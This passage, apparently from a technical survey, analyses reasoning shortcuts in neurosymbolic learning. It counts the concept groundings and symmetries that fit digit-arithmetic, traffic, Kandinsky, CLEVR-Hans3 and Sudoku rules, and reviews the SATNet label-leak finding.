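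Their first theorem is that if D is below this maximum and the network can learn any map, some network has no label loss and an unlimited loss on the concepts. To get a finite bound, they restrict the network. One option is to require that its largest probability for any input is at most η times its smallest. The expected shortcut risk is then at most

½ ln(C − D) + ln η + ½ ln C.

The other option is to assume that pre-training keeps the network from giving any wrong combination a probability above a small limit. This changes only the part of the bound that does not depend on D. For a training set of N examples, the bound also includes terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√N and a term for the richness of the family of networks. More complex rules, more examples and a more limited network all lower the bound.

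The bound is loose in small cases. For the car with η = 9, it is about 3.2, while a network that assigns equal probability to all four combinations has a concept loss of ln 4, or about 1.4. D can also be the same for rules with different numbers of groundings. XOR has D = 2, the same as "or" with equally common labels, but a network that reads each bit separately has two groundings for XOR and one for "or". D also doesn't reflect whether positions share a network.

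Yang and colleagues tested the prediction about rules on six versions of digit addition, each with 30,000 training examples. The simplest form of abductive learning classified 82% of the digits correctly on the version with the most complex rules, by their measure, and 32% on the version with the least complex, but both averages had standard deviations above 30 percentage points. DeepProbLog's accuracy did not follow the trend consistently. It was 23% on the most complex version, 53% on the third most complex and 3% on the least complex. Yang and colleagues attribute its low accuracy on the most complex versions to unstable training.

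Marconato and colleagues see the bound and their own formula as complementary. Both imply that even unlimited data cannot determine the concepts when several combinations of concepts share a label and nothing restricts the network. The formula describes networks that have reached the maximum likelihood, whereas a bound on the risk can also apply to networks that have not. No theory yet combines the two.

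### What an audit of the rules can establish

Even if rules are only one cause of ambiguity, developers can examine them before they have any data or a trained network. Takemura and colleagues wrote a procedure in Answer Set Programming, a logic language for search problems, that checks whether a set of rules allows only the intended mapping. If it finds another, the developers can change the rules before paying for images. More examples with the same kind of label won't remove the symmetry.

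A finding that only the intended grounding fits is less reliable, because it holds under some changes and not others. It still holds if the developers choose a more restricted network or add a loss term that the intended grounding satisfies. It may not hold if the training data lack some combinations, or if the system learns its rules. Even when the full rule is unambiguous, the remaining data can be as little as the pair 0 + 1 = 1.

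Supporters of the four-cause view can also check a task before training. The counting program in rsbench applies the 2023 formula to the combinations of concepts that developers expect in their data. Trying every grounding is impractical because k yes/no concepts have 2ᵏ combinations and (2ᵏ) to the power 2ᵏ maps between those combinations. That makes 256 maps for two concepts and more than 16 million for three. The program instead translates the conditions into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. To keep this manageable, it assumes that the network processes each object separately.

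The procedure of Takemura and colleagues also assumes that the network gives each kind of image the same symbol wherever it appears. For three-bit parity, this leaves only the intended grounding. But if a developer then trains a separate network for each position, three shortcuts still fit every label.

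## Arithmetic rules that fix the digits and rules that do not

In tasks with two digits, small details of the rule can greatly change how many groundings fit the labels, and these groundings can be counted by hand. Suppose that each input consists of two images of handwritten digits, that one network reads each image separately, and that the training data contain all 100 ordered pairs of digits. A grounding is then a single map α that gives each digit one of the symbols 0 to 9, so there are 10¹⁰ (ten billion) possible groundings. Under these assumptions, the number that fit the labels depends only on the rule.

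### The sum and its last digit

If the label is the full sum, a grounding fits when α(a) + α(b) = a + b for every pair of digits. A pair of equal digits gives 2α(a) = 2a, so α(a) = a, and only the intended grounding remains. Pairs of equal digits are not necessary, because for three different digits a, b and c, adding the equations for (a, b) and (a, c) and subtracting the one for (b, c) also gives 2α(a) = 2a.

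The result requires the network to read each image by itself. Marconato and colleagues describe an adder with ten symbols for the left digit and another ten for the right, and they point out that it might use the left symbols for the right digit and vice versa. Every sum would still be correct, but someone who reused the network to read two-digit numbers would get 73 instead of 37. A network that sees both images at once can make this exchange and many others. The counting method used for the two-bit rules gives about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ groundings that fit the 19 sums.

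Suppose the label is only the last digit of the sum, so 7 + 8 has the label 5. If one network reads each image separately, a pair of equal digits requires 2α(a) and 2a to end in the same digit, so α(a) is either a or differs from it by 5. If α kept one digit and moved another by 5, their sum would change by 5 and its last digit would be wrong. The network must therefore keep all the digits or move them all by 5.

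When the label is the last digit of the sum of two digits, two groundings fit. One is the intended grounding, and the other maps each digit d to d + 5 modulo 10, which swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. A network that learns the second grounding misreads every image but still gets every label right. For example, it reads 7 + 8 as 2 + 3, and both sums end in 5.

### Why the ends of the number range matter

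The full sum of two digits determines how each digit must be read, but the last digit of the sum does not. Suppose each image has its own network, and the two networks read the digits a and b as α₁(a) and α₂(b). If the sum is correct for all pairs, then α₁(a) + α₂(b) = a + b, so α₁(a) − a = b − α₂(b). The left side does not depend on b and the right side does not depend on a, so both must equal a constant, k. The first network therefore adds k to every digit and the second subtracts k. For the full sum, k must be 0, because any other shift would move some digits outside the range 0 to 9. If only the last digit of the sum has to be correct, any whole number k works, because a shifted digit wraps around from 9 to 0.

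For the full sum, k must be 0. If k were positive, the first network would need a symbol for 9 + k, and if k were negative, the second network would need one for a number above 9. Xu uses this argument to prove that addition has no symmetry that relabels digit values throughout the system, even when each position has its own relabeling.

When the rule gives only the last digit of the sum, 9 + 1 wraps around to 0, so adding k to one digit and subtracting k from the other leaves the result unchanged. This works for all ten values of k, so separate networks for the two images have ten groundings. A shared network applies the same shift to both images, so adding k must have the same effect as subtracting it, which is true only when k is 0 or 5.

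If the label is the remainder after dividing the sum by 12, the rule fixes the digits again. The only shift that could be added to every digit without changing the label is 6, since adding 6 to both digits adds 12 to the sum. But this would turn a 4 into a 10, which is not one of the network's symbols. When the sum is divided by 10 instead, the corresponding shift is 5. Counting wraps from 9 back to 0, so this shift always turns a digit into another digit, and the rule does not fix the digits.

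Xu proves that a relabeling preserves a rule exactly when, for each label, it preserves the set of assignments with that label. When the label is the sum of two digits, this fixes the digits one at a time. Only the assignment 0, 0 has the sum 0, so the relabeling must keep 0 fixed in both positions. The assignments with the sum 1 are 0, 1 and 1, 0. Since 0 is fixed, 1 must be too. The sum 2 then fixes 2, and so on up to 9. When the label is only the last digit of the sum, each label has ten assignments, so no label fixes a first digit in this way.

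### Two rules with yes/no labels

If the label gives only the parity of the sum (odd or even), far more groundings fit. If α preserves the parity of one digit and reverses that of another, the sum of those two digits changes parity and no longer matches the label. So α must either preserve the parity of all ten digits or reverse it for all ten. In either case, each digit can map to any of five symbols, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 maps. Altogether, 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 groundings fit.

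The factor of 2 comes from the choice between a convention and its negation, as in the XOR rule, and the factor of 5¹⁰ arises because the rule depends only on each digit's parity. Pairs of equal digits fixed every digit for the full sum, but they don't constrain the network here, because their sum is even whichever digit the network assigns to both.

Few of these groundings are one-to-one. If α preserves parity, it can map the five even digits one-to-one onto the five even symbols in 5! = 120 ways, and the odd digits onto the odd symbols in another 120, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 maps. Another 14,400 reverse the parity, for a total of 28,800. These are exactly the symmetries of the rule that a shared network can apply. The other 19,502,450 groundings merge at least two digits, as when a network reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. Only about one shortcut in 678 is related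 to the intended grounding by a symmetry. A reconstruction loss, which penalizes merging, would remove most of the shortcuts but still leave 28,799.

A yes/no label can fix every digit, even though it carries much less information than a sum. Suppose the label shows whether the first digit is smaller than the second. A grounding fits only if α(0) < α(1) < … < α(9), and the only way to arrange ten different symbols in increasing order is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9.

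Comparison fails the simple test for shared networks described above, because all pairs of equal digits have the label "no". The pairs of different digits are still enough to fix the digits.

### Rules that consist of a few sums

The benchmark tasks usually include far fewer than all 100 pairs. MNIST-Half, named after a standard collection of handwritten digit images, uses only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The network can assign only the symbols 0 to 4. The first two sums fix 0 and 1. If t is the symbol for 2, the other two sums require the symbol for 3 to be 5 − t and the symbol for 4 to be 6 − t. Neither can be larger than 4, so t is 2, 3 or 4, and three groundings fit.

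| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intended (t = 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| shortcut (t = 3) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| shortcut (t = 4) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both shortcuts use a symbol twice, so only the intended grounding is one-to-one. The example also shows that rules can fix the digits without connecting them all. No sum links 0 or 1 to the other three digits, yet Takemura and colleagues find that the four sums and the one-to-one requirement leave a single grounding. They attribute this to the strength of the constraints, which they do not formally define. The number of available symbols also affects how many groundings fit the sums. If the network could output all ten digits, t could be anything from 0 to 5 and six groundings would fit, though only the intended one would be one-to-one.

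Whether symmetry explains the two shortcuts depends on how symmetry is defined. Takemura and colleagues require one permutation to apply to the whole grounding. Under that definition, each of the three groundings is in its own orbit, because each shortcut merges a different pair of digits.

Xu reports the opposite for the same three groundings, that they form a single orbit and symmetry explains all of them, because Xu allows a different permutation of the symbols for each kind of image. For images of a 2, the permutation turns 2 into 3, 3 into 4 and 4 into 2. For images of a 3, it turns 3 into 2, 2 into 1 and 1 into 3, and for images of a 4, it turns 4 into 3, 3 into 2 and 2 into 4. Applying all three at once moves from each row of the table to the next. The calculation is correct, but nobody could repair a trained network this way. Once a network labels both 2s and 4s as 3, renaming the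 3 cannot separate them again, because the right new name depends on which digit the image shows. A single orbit therefore doesn't mean that the shortcuts are renamings of the correct concepts.

MNIST-EvenOdd uses all ten digits, but never an even and an odd digit together. The count below takes it to consist of eight sums:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12 for the even digits
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12 for the odd digits

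If t is the symbol for 6, the sums determine the other even digits: α(0) = 6 − t, α(4) = 10 − t, α(8) = 2 + t and α(2) = 8 − t. Symbols range from 0 to 9, so t must be at least 1 to keep α(4) within 9 and at most 6 to keep α(0) from being negative, which leaves six ways to read the even digits. If s is the symbol for 1, the odd digits follow in the same way: α(5) = 6 − s, α(9) = 10 − s, α(3) = 2 + s and α(7) = 8 − s, with s also between 1 and 6.

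| t | Symbols for 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | s | Symbols for 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 3 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 4 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
| 2 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 1 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

No sum connects the even digits to the odd ones, so any reading on the left can go with any reading on the right, and 6 × 6 = 36 groundings fit. Only the first and last rows contain no repeated symbol. A one-to-one grounding must use both first rows or both last rows, because a first row and a last row together use the same five symbols twice. The first rows give the intended grounding. The last rows give d → d + 5 modulo 10 again, which sends 0 to 5, 1 to 6 and so on.

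Takemura and colleagues report 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd, one of which is one-to-one. They don't print the sums they used, but the eight sums above give the same two counts. For MNIST-Half they report two shortcuts, neither of them one-to-one, which also matches the count by hand. A third task, MNIST-Math, has four kinds of image and four shortcuts. None of these shortcuts is one-to-one, so of the five groundings that fit, only the intended one gives each digit its own symbol. Their solver took about 0.3 seconds for each task.

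The shift by 5 survives in MNIST-EvenOdd, even though the labels are full sums and not just last digits, because each of the eight pairs contains one digit below 5 and one digit of 5 or more. The shift raises the smaller digit by 5 and lowers the larger by 5, so the sum stays the same. It would change the sum of two small digits, turning 0 + 1 into 5 + 6. Adding the single example 0 + 1 = 1 would eliminate all 35 shortcuts. If t and s are the values assigned to the digits 6 and 1, this example requires 6 − t + s = 1, and the only solution with t and s between 1 and 6 is the intended one. If the data contained all pairs, sums at the ends of the range, such as 0 + 0 = 0, would rule out the shift, but none of the eight pairs has such a sum.

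The shift is a symmetry of MNIST-EvenOdd only among one-to-one groundings. It exchanges the two one-to-one groundings but doesn't preserve the full set of 36. For example, it changes the reading 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 of the even digits to 9, 1, 3, 7, 9, so 0 and 6 are read as 9 and 7, which sum to 16 instead of 6. Xu gives a smaller example, a rule that two yes/no concepts must not both be "yes". The one-to-one solutions are "yes, no" and "no, yes", and exchanging the two values turns each into the other. But "no, no" is also a solution, and the exchange turns it into "yes, yes", which breaks the rule.

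### Multiplication and the effect of zero

With a shared network and all 100 pairs, multiplication fixes the digits, as addition does. A pair of equal digits gives α(a)² = a², and since the symbols are not negative, α(a) = a. Separate networks don't allow shortcuts either. The pair 1 and 1 has the product 1, so both networks must read a 1 as 1, and the pairs that contain a 1 then fix all the other digits.

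If the label is only the last digit of the product, a shared network can fit the labels in a second way, by replacing each digit d with 10 − d and leaving 0 alone. It then reads 3 × 4 as 7 × 6, and the products, 12 and 42, both end in 2. This works because 10 − d acts as −d when only the last digit counts, so the two minus signs cancel in the product. With ordinary products, a network can't do this because the digits stop at 0 and it has no symbols for negative numbers.

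These counts cover groundings. If a network misreads an individual image, the relevant alternatives are the concept assignments with the same label as the true one. Xu measures how many of these assignments are related by symmetry. The unexplained-pair rate is the share of pairs of assignments with the same label that lie in different orbits, so it is 0% if all these assignments form one orbit. Here a symmetry may permute the digits differently in each of the two positions.

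The product 12 has four assignments: 2 and 6, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, and 6 and 2. Each first digit goes with only one second digit, so one can permute the first digits in any way and permute the second digits to match, which means all four assignments lie in one orbit. The same is true for every sum, and Xu finds that it also holds for 31 of the 32 products that have more than one assignment, the exception being 0.

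The product is 0 if at least one digit is 0, so it has 19 assignments: 0 and 0, nine in which only the first digit is 0, and nine in which only the second is. As the first digit, 0 occurs in ten of these assignments and every other digit occurs in one. A symmetry maps the assignments that start with a given digit one-to-one onto those that start with its replacement, so the two digits must occur equally often. It therefore has to keep 0 as 0 in the first position, and for the same reason in the second. It can permute the other nine digits freely. The orbits are:

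- 0 and 0, alone
- the nine assignments from 0, 1 to 0, 9
- the nine assignments from 1, 0 to 9, 0

Nineteen assignments form 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs. Each of the two orbits of nine contains 36 of them, so symmetry relates 72 pairs and leaves 99, an unexplained-pair rate of 57.89%. This rate is an average over the possible true assignments. If the true digits are 0 and 7, symmetry explains eight of the 18 alternatives, and if they are 0 and 0, it explains none. Allowing the two positions to be swapped would merge the two orbits of nine, but 0 and 0 would still be in an orbit of its own, so the rate would be 10.5%.

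Zero is an absorbing element of multiplication, meaning that any number multiplied by zero gives zero. If the network assigns the two images independent probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being 0, the probability that their product is 0 is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Once p₁ is 1, this probability is also 1, whatever the network predicts for the second image. A 7 next to a clear 0 therefore does not affect how the network learns to read a 7. The network learns that from pairs in which the 7 appears next to a nonzero digit, so the grounding as a whole is still fixed.

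A product is 0 if either digit is 0, whatever the other digit is, just as a red light makes the pedestrian irrelevant in the car's rule. A network can therefore misread one digit and still get the label right when the product is 0. For any other product, changing only one digit always changes the label, so the network can only get the label right with wrong digits if it misreads both. In Xu's main experiment, all the errors that left the label correct occurred when the product was 0.

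Unequal counts have sources other than zero. The rsbench collection also includes a digit rule with four labels. Three each have an arithmetic condition, and the fourth covers everything else. Xu measures an unexplained-pair rate of 0% for each of the first three labels and 79.43% for the fourth.

The rates also change if one allows only the relabelings that a shared network can apply, which use the same permutation for both images. Such a permutation can't turn two equal digits into two different ones. The sum 2, for example, then has two orbits, one containing (1, 1) and the other containing (0, 2) and (2, 0), so symmetry leaves two of the three pairs unexplained. Xu counts thirteen labels with more than one orbit under this restriction: the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 0, 4, 9, 16 and 36. Of these, only the product 0 also splits without the restriction.

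The table below gives the groundings for a shared network that reads each image separately. For the first six rules, the training data contain all 100 pairs. A symmetry here is a single permutation of the symbols that preserves the set of one-to-one groundings.

| Rule | Groundings that fit | One-to-one groundings | Symmetries | Does the rule fix the digits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full sum | 1 | 1 | identity only | yes |
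| last digit of the sum | 2 | 2 | identity and d → d + 5 modulo 10 | no |
| parity of the sum | 19,531,250 | 28,800 | 28,800 | no |
| first digit smaller than the second | 1 | 1 | identity only | yes |
| full product | 1 | 1 | identity only | yes, but single images next to a 0 remain ambiguous |
| last digit of the product | 2 | 2 | identity and d → 10 − d, with 0 unchanged | no |
| MNIST-Half | 3 | 1 | identity only | only if each digit must have its own symbol |
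| MNIST-EvenOdd | 36 | 2 | identity and d → d + 5 modulo 10 | no |
| MNIST-Math | 5 | 1 | identity only | only if each digit must have its own symbol |

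## Traffic rules and visual puzzles

In the arithmetic tasks every concept is a digit, so a relabeling can permute ten symbols. The driving tasks in rsbench instead have twenty yes/no concepts, such as "red light", "green light", "person" and "car". The rule turns them into four yes/no actions: stop, move forward, turn left and turn right. One task, BDD-OIA, consists of dashcam images, and the other, SDD-OIA, of rendered 3D traffic scenes, 6,820 of them for training. Both use the same rule. (They also list a 21st concept, "road clear", but it is true exactly when there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle, so it adds no information.)

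The only way to relabel the values of a yes/no concept is to negate it. Xu searched for every set of concepts that one can negate without changing the actions, and found only one such set, containing a single concept.

### Twenty concepts and four actions

The driving rule has three parts with no concepts in common. Eight concepts describe the road ahead and determine whether the car stops or moves forward, six determine whether it can turn left, and six whether it can turn right. The car moves forward exactly when it doesn't stop, so only eight of the sixteen combinations of actions can occur, including some that pair "stop" with a turn.

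The parts are independent, so the number of concept assignments for a label is the product of three numbers, one for each part. Xu's totals imply that 6 of the 256 combinations of front concepts let the car move and 250 make it stop. For each turn, 7 of the 64 combinations allow it and 57 don't.

| Actions | Front × left × right | Concept assignments | Unexplained-pair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop, no turn | 250 × 57 × 57 | 812,250 | 99.9999% |
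| stop, one turn (left or right) | 250 × 7 × 57 | 99,750 for each turn | 99.9990% |
| stop, both turns | 250 × 7 × 7 | 12,250 | 99.9918% |
| forward, no turn | 6 × 57 × 57 | 19,494 | 99.9949% |
| forward, one turn (left or right) | 6 × 7 × 57 | 2,394 for each turn | 99.9582% |
| forward, both turns | 6 × 7 × 7 | 294 | 99.6587% |

The only concept that can be negated is "follow", which stands for following the traffic ahead. It appears in the condition for moving forward, "green light, or follow, or road clear". But any obstacle makes the car stop, so whenever the car doesn't have to stop, the road is clear and the condition is true whatever value the network gives "follow". The concept therefore has no effect on any label, and the network can't learn it from training on the actions. The network could negate it, always predict "true" for it, or use it to encode something unrelated, such as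 the weather.

Negating "follow" always changes the assignment, so every orbit contains exactly two assignments. For the label "stop, no turn", symmetry therefore explains one of the 812,249 alternatives to any given assignment and leaves the other 812,248 (99.9999%) unexplained. In general, if all concepts are yes/no, a label with n assignments and g symmetries has an unexplained-pair rate of 1 − (g − 1)/(n − 1). The rates in the table have so many nines because n is large, and all they show about the rule's symmetries is that g is 2.

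Many of these assignments describe scenes that can't exist, such as those where the same light is both red and green, a lane is both present and absent, or a turn lane that isn't there has a green light. When Xu repeated the count without them, the number of assignments per label fell by a factor of 2.6 to 6.7, and the rates stayed between 96.97% and 99.9993%.

Removing the impossible scenes also made a second concept, "green light", irrelevant on the four labels with "forward". If red and green can't occur together, the car can move only when there is no red light, and a clear road is then enough, with or without a green light. These labels therefore have four symmetries. The lowest rate is for "forward, both turns", where 100 assignments remain and symmetry explains 3 of the 99 alternatives. On the "stop" labels the green light still matters, because adding one to a scene with a red light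 produces an impossible scene, so no relabeling of "green light" works for the whole system.

The counts so far are of concept assignments. For a network that reads the whole scene at once, the label "stop, no turn" alone has 812,250 to the power 812,250 groundings, a number with about 4.8 million digits. Takemura and colleagues searched for groundings that give each kind of output a single symbol. They stopped at 10,000 for each driving task, and still reached that limit when they required one-to-one groundings. But they used two to eight invented scenes per task instead of the real training data. More examples can only remove groundings, so the number for the full data could be much lower.

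### Mistaking a pedestrian for a red light

The driving tasks became well known for the confusion between pedestrians and red lights. Xu compares the assignment in which only "person" is true with the one in which only "red light" is true. Both have the label "stop, no turn", but the only symmetry changes a different concept, "follow", so it cannot turn one assignment into the other. The two are therefore in different orbits, and this confusion, the best-known reasoning shortcut, counts as unexplained.

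However, this result only covers negation. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights swaps the two concepts instead of negating them. A value relabeling can't produce this swap because it never moves a value from one concept to another. Under the simplified rule that Marconato and colleagues use, the swap preserves every label.

Swapping the pedestrian and red light concepts doesn't preserve every label under the full rule, which follows from Xu's counts. Six combinations of the front concepts let the car move. None includes an obstacle, and "follow" is irrelevant, so the six come from three combinations of the green light, the red light and one other front concept. Excluding scenes with both lights makes the green light irrelevant for moving. This is only possible if two of the three combinations have no red light and differ only in the green one, while the third has both lights.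 So the rule lets the car move in some scenes with both lights on, but never with a person in the road. A network that swaps the two concepts would report a pedestrian under a green light as a red light and a green light together, and in some of these scenes the rule would then give "forward" instead of "stop".

The network can avoid this mistake by merging concepts instead of swapping them. Whenever a person is present, it can output a red light, no green light and no person. A red light without a green one always makes the car stop, so all the labels are correct.

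Other concept swaps do preserve the full rule. "Car", "person", "rider" and "other obstacle" all make the vehicle stop, so a network can permute them in 4! = 24 ways. This is just as dangerous as the red-light confusion, because if a network labels pedestrians as cars, the emergency rule will let the vehicle drive into a pedestrian. Together with the negation of "follow", these swaps give 48 relabelings, which connect an assignment to at most 47 of the 812,249 alternatives. The unexplained-pair rate would therefore stay above 99.99%, even though the swaps explain a mistake that a developer would care about.

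### Kandinsky patterns

Kandinsky patterns are figures made of simple colored shapes. In the version Xu measures, a figure has three objects, each a circle, square or triangle in red, yellow or blue. It is positive if two of the objects have the same shape and color and the third has a different shape, in any color.

To count the positive figures, choose the matching pair (3 ways), its shape (3) and color (3), and the shape (2) and color (3) of the remaining object. This gives 162 of the 729 possible figures. The rule has 36 symmetries. They consist of the 3! permutations of the shapes combined with the 3! permutations of the colors, applied to all three objects alike. None of them changes which objects match, or whether the odd object has the same color as the pair. The figures therefore form six orbits:

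| Color of the odd object | Objects 1 and 2 match | Objects 1 and 3 match | Objects 2 and 3 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| different from the pair's | 36 figures | 36 figures | 36 figures |
| same as the pair's | 18 figures | 18 figures | 18 figures |

Of the 13,041 pairs of positive figures, 10,692 contain figures from different orbits, so the unexplained-pair rate is 81.99%. Symmetry explains 35 of the 161 alternatives for a figure in one of the larger orbits, and only 17 for a figure in a smaller one.

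No value relabeling can turn every figure in which objects 1 and 2 match into one in which objects 1 and 3 match, even if each object has its own relabeling. A relabeling can do this for a single figure, such as a red circle, another red circle and a blue square. Exchanging red with blue and circle with square, but only for objects 2 and 3, gives a red circle, a blue square and a red circle. Objects 1 and 3 now match, so the figure is still positive. But if object 3 is a yellow square instead, the same relabeling gives a red circle, a blue square and a yellow circle, and no two of these match.

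Xu proves that every such attempt fails. When objects 1 and 2 match, the figure is positive whether object 3 is red, yellow or blue. A relabeling turns these three figures into three others that also differ only in the color of object 3, with each color appearing once. Suppose objects 1 and 2 no longer match after the relabeling. For all three figures to stay positive, object 3 would have to match object 1 or object 2 in each of them. But it matches object 1 in only one figure and object 2 in only one, so one of the three figures is negative. A symmetry must therefore keep objects 1 and 2 matching, and the same argument works for the other two pairs.

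The proof needs at least three colors. Xu found by enumeration that the three kinds of figure also stay separate with two colors, but merge into one orbit if all objects have the same color, because the rule then requires only that exactly two shapes be equal. If circle, square and triangle are 0, 1 and 2, exactly two shapes are equal when the sum of the three numbers is not a multiple of 3. One can then move object 1's shape one step forward and object 2's one step back without changing the sum's remainder after division by 3, which turns circle, circle, square into square, triangle, square. The same kind of shift between two positions made the last digit of a sum ambiguous.

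Allowing the three objects to change places as well raises the number of symmetries from 36 to 216. The six orbits merge into two, with 108 figures in which the odd object has a different color from the pair and 54 in which it has the same color. The unexplained-pair rate falls to 44.72%. The higher rate is appropriate if the network always lists the objects in a fixed order, such as left to right, because moving a match from objects 1 and 2 to objects 1 and 3 is then a misreading of the figure. If the network can list them in any order, the two reports may describe the same figure, so the lower rate is appropriate.

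These numbers apply to a rule about one figure. In the default rsbench task, each input consists of several figures. As Bortolotti and colleagues define it, the label is positive if all the figures have the same number of objects that share a color, or all have the same number that share a shape. Color and shape play the same role in this rule, so a network can report every object's color as its shape and its shape as its color and still get all the labels right. An analysis of value relabelings can't find this concept swap. The swap fails in the one-figure rule because the odd object must differ in shape but not in color.

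### Two objects that can trade roles

CLEVR-Hans3, which Stammer and colleagues introduced in 2021, contains rendered scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. Each of its three classes requires two particular objects. Either object can come first in the network's output, so each rule has two cases joined by an "or", much as the Kandinsky rule has three. Xu therefore expected all three classes to have several orbits, but two had only one.

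| Class rule | Concept assignments | Relabeling that reverses the order | Orbits | Unexplained-pair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a large cube and a large cylinder | 512 | exchange cube and cylinder | 1 | 0% |
| a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | 8 | exchange large with small and blue with yellow | 1 | 0% |
| a small metal cube and a small sphere | 256 | none | 4 | 75.29% |

In the rule with the cube and the cylinder, swapping the two shapes for both objects turns "cube first" into "cylinder first". Color and material don't matter, so they can be permuted freely, and together these changes can turn any valid report into any other. The rule with the two spheres works the same way, except that the sizes and colors have to be swapped together.

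This method fails for the metal cube and the sphere because the sphere can also be rubber. Suppose the network outputs a rubber sphere first and a metal cube second. Exchanging the shapes to reverse the order would make the first object a rubber cube, which the rule doesn't allow. Exchanging rubber and metal as well would fix this output but break others, such as those in which both objects are metal. The four orbits correspond to the combinations of the two possible orders and the sphere's two possible materials.

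Xu had recorded fifteen predictions about different rules before measuring them, and only the predictions for these two classes were wrong. These errors led to a more precise condition. If symmetries can turn any case of an "or" into any other, and the assignments within one case form a single orbit, then all the assignments form a single orbit. The predictions are comments in the released code without an independent timestamp, so readers have to trust that they were written before the measurements.

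Even with a single orbit, a network trained only on the rule with the cube and the cylinder could label every cube a cylinder and every cylinder a cube. The three class rules together prevent this, because a relabeling of the whole system must preserve all of them. The metal cube fixes what "cube" and "metal" mean, the large cube fixes "large", and the spheres then fix "blue" and "yellow". If the network processes both objects in the same way, only the six colors that no rule mentions remain ambiguous, and the network can permute them in 6! = 720 ways.

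### Sudoku

A valid Sudoku grid has nine different symbols in each row, column and 3 × 3 box. Any relabeling of the nine symbols keeps a valid grid valid, since different symbols stay different. There are 9! = 362,880 such relabelings.

Suppose that one network reads every cell and the label only shows whether the grid is valid. If the network gave two digits the same symbol, every valid grid would have a repeated symbol in each row and would count as invalid. So the network must use a different symbol for each of the nine digits, but it can match symbols to digits in any way. Exactly 362,880 groundings fit, and they form a single orbit. The network can therefore learn from the rule to sort the images into nine groups, but not which group is which digit.

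If each of the 81 cells has its own network and the training set contains only valid grids, each network can always output the digit that one fixed valid grid has in that cell, whatever its image shows. Including invalid grids in the training set would rule this out.

Xu counted the symmetries of smaller grids exactly. A 4 × 4 Sudoku uses four symbols and has 2 × 2 boxes. A Latin square has the same row and column rules but no boxes.

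| Grid | Valid grids | Symmetries | Orbits | Unexplained-pair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 Latin square | 12 | 6 | 2 | 54.55% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 288 | 24 | 12 | 91.99% |
| 4 × 4 Latin square | 576 | 24 | 24 | 96.00% |

Every symmetry here uses the same relabeling in all cells, although each cell could in principle have its own. When one of two cells in the same row contains a 4, the other can contain 1, 2 or 3. After the relabeling, the first cell's new symbol for 4 must still differ from the second cell's new symbols for 1, 2 and 3, which leaves only the second cell's new symbol for 4. The two relabelings therefore agree on 4, and for the same reason on every other digit. Rows and columns connect all the cells, so they all share one relabeling.

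That leaves 4! = 24 symmetries for 4 × 4 grids. An orbit can't contain more grids than there are symmetries, so the 288 grids fall into at least 12 orbits. Relabeling can turn any one grid into 23 of the other 287. It can't reach the remaining 264, which make up the 91.99%.

This percentage applies only to misreadings of individual images, so it is of little use for judging what a network can systematically get wrong. To turn one grid into another from a different orbit, a network would have to read the same digit as different symbols in different cells. A network that reads every cell the same way is limited to the 24 groundings, and symmetry explains all of them.

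### SATNet and the missing digit labels

Sudoku was also an early example of how correct answers on a visual task can hide a failure to learn concepts. SATNet, a neural network layer published by Wang and colleagues in 2019, learns logical rules from examples by approximately solving a MAXSAT problem, which means finding values that satisfy as many conditions as possible. Combined with an image classifier, it seemed to learn to solve Sudoku puzzles from pictures of the given digits, without anyone programming the rules.

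In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang and colleagues (2020) found that SATNet's published code exposed the labels of the digits in the pictures during training. Without these labels, SATNet solved none of the test puzzles, though it could still solve Sudoku when it received symbols instead of pictures. They pointed out that anyone who has the labels could train a digit classifier separately and give SATNet the digits directly. They also proposed a much easier test, in which SATNet only has to map images of digits to the right symbols, and found that it failed even this unless they configured it carefully.

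Marconato and colleagues list this work among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts, but unlike in the other cases, SATNet without the leaked labels also got the answers wrong. The symmetry of Sudoku doesn't explain this failure, because the training data include the correct digits for the empty cells even when the given digits are unlabeled. With fixed Sudoku rules, a network that consistently swapped 3s and 7s when reading the puzzle would fill in 7s where the answer has 3s, and training would penalize it. SATNet's learned rules could in principle undo the swap, but then it would have solved the puzzles. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to learn concepts and rules together from the answers, even when the answers contain enough information.

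Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) solved the problem in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* by adding a step before the main training. A generative network first sorts the digit images into clusters without labels, which keeps the system from merging different digits. The system then only has to learn from the solved puzzles which symbol belongs to which cluster. This method reached full accuracy without the leaked labels.

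*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) trained the improved SATNet on a harder set of visual Sudoku boards, and the network solved none of them completely. Another network had done well on Sudoku in text form, but an extended version of it did no better than chance when the same boards were given as images. The paper's own design, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, learned visual Sudoku without a separate clustering step.

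## Whether trained networks make the errors that symmetry predicts

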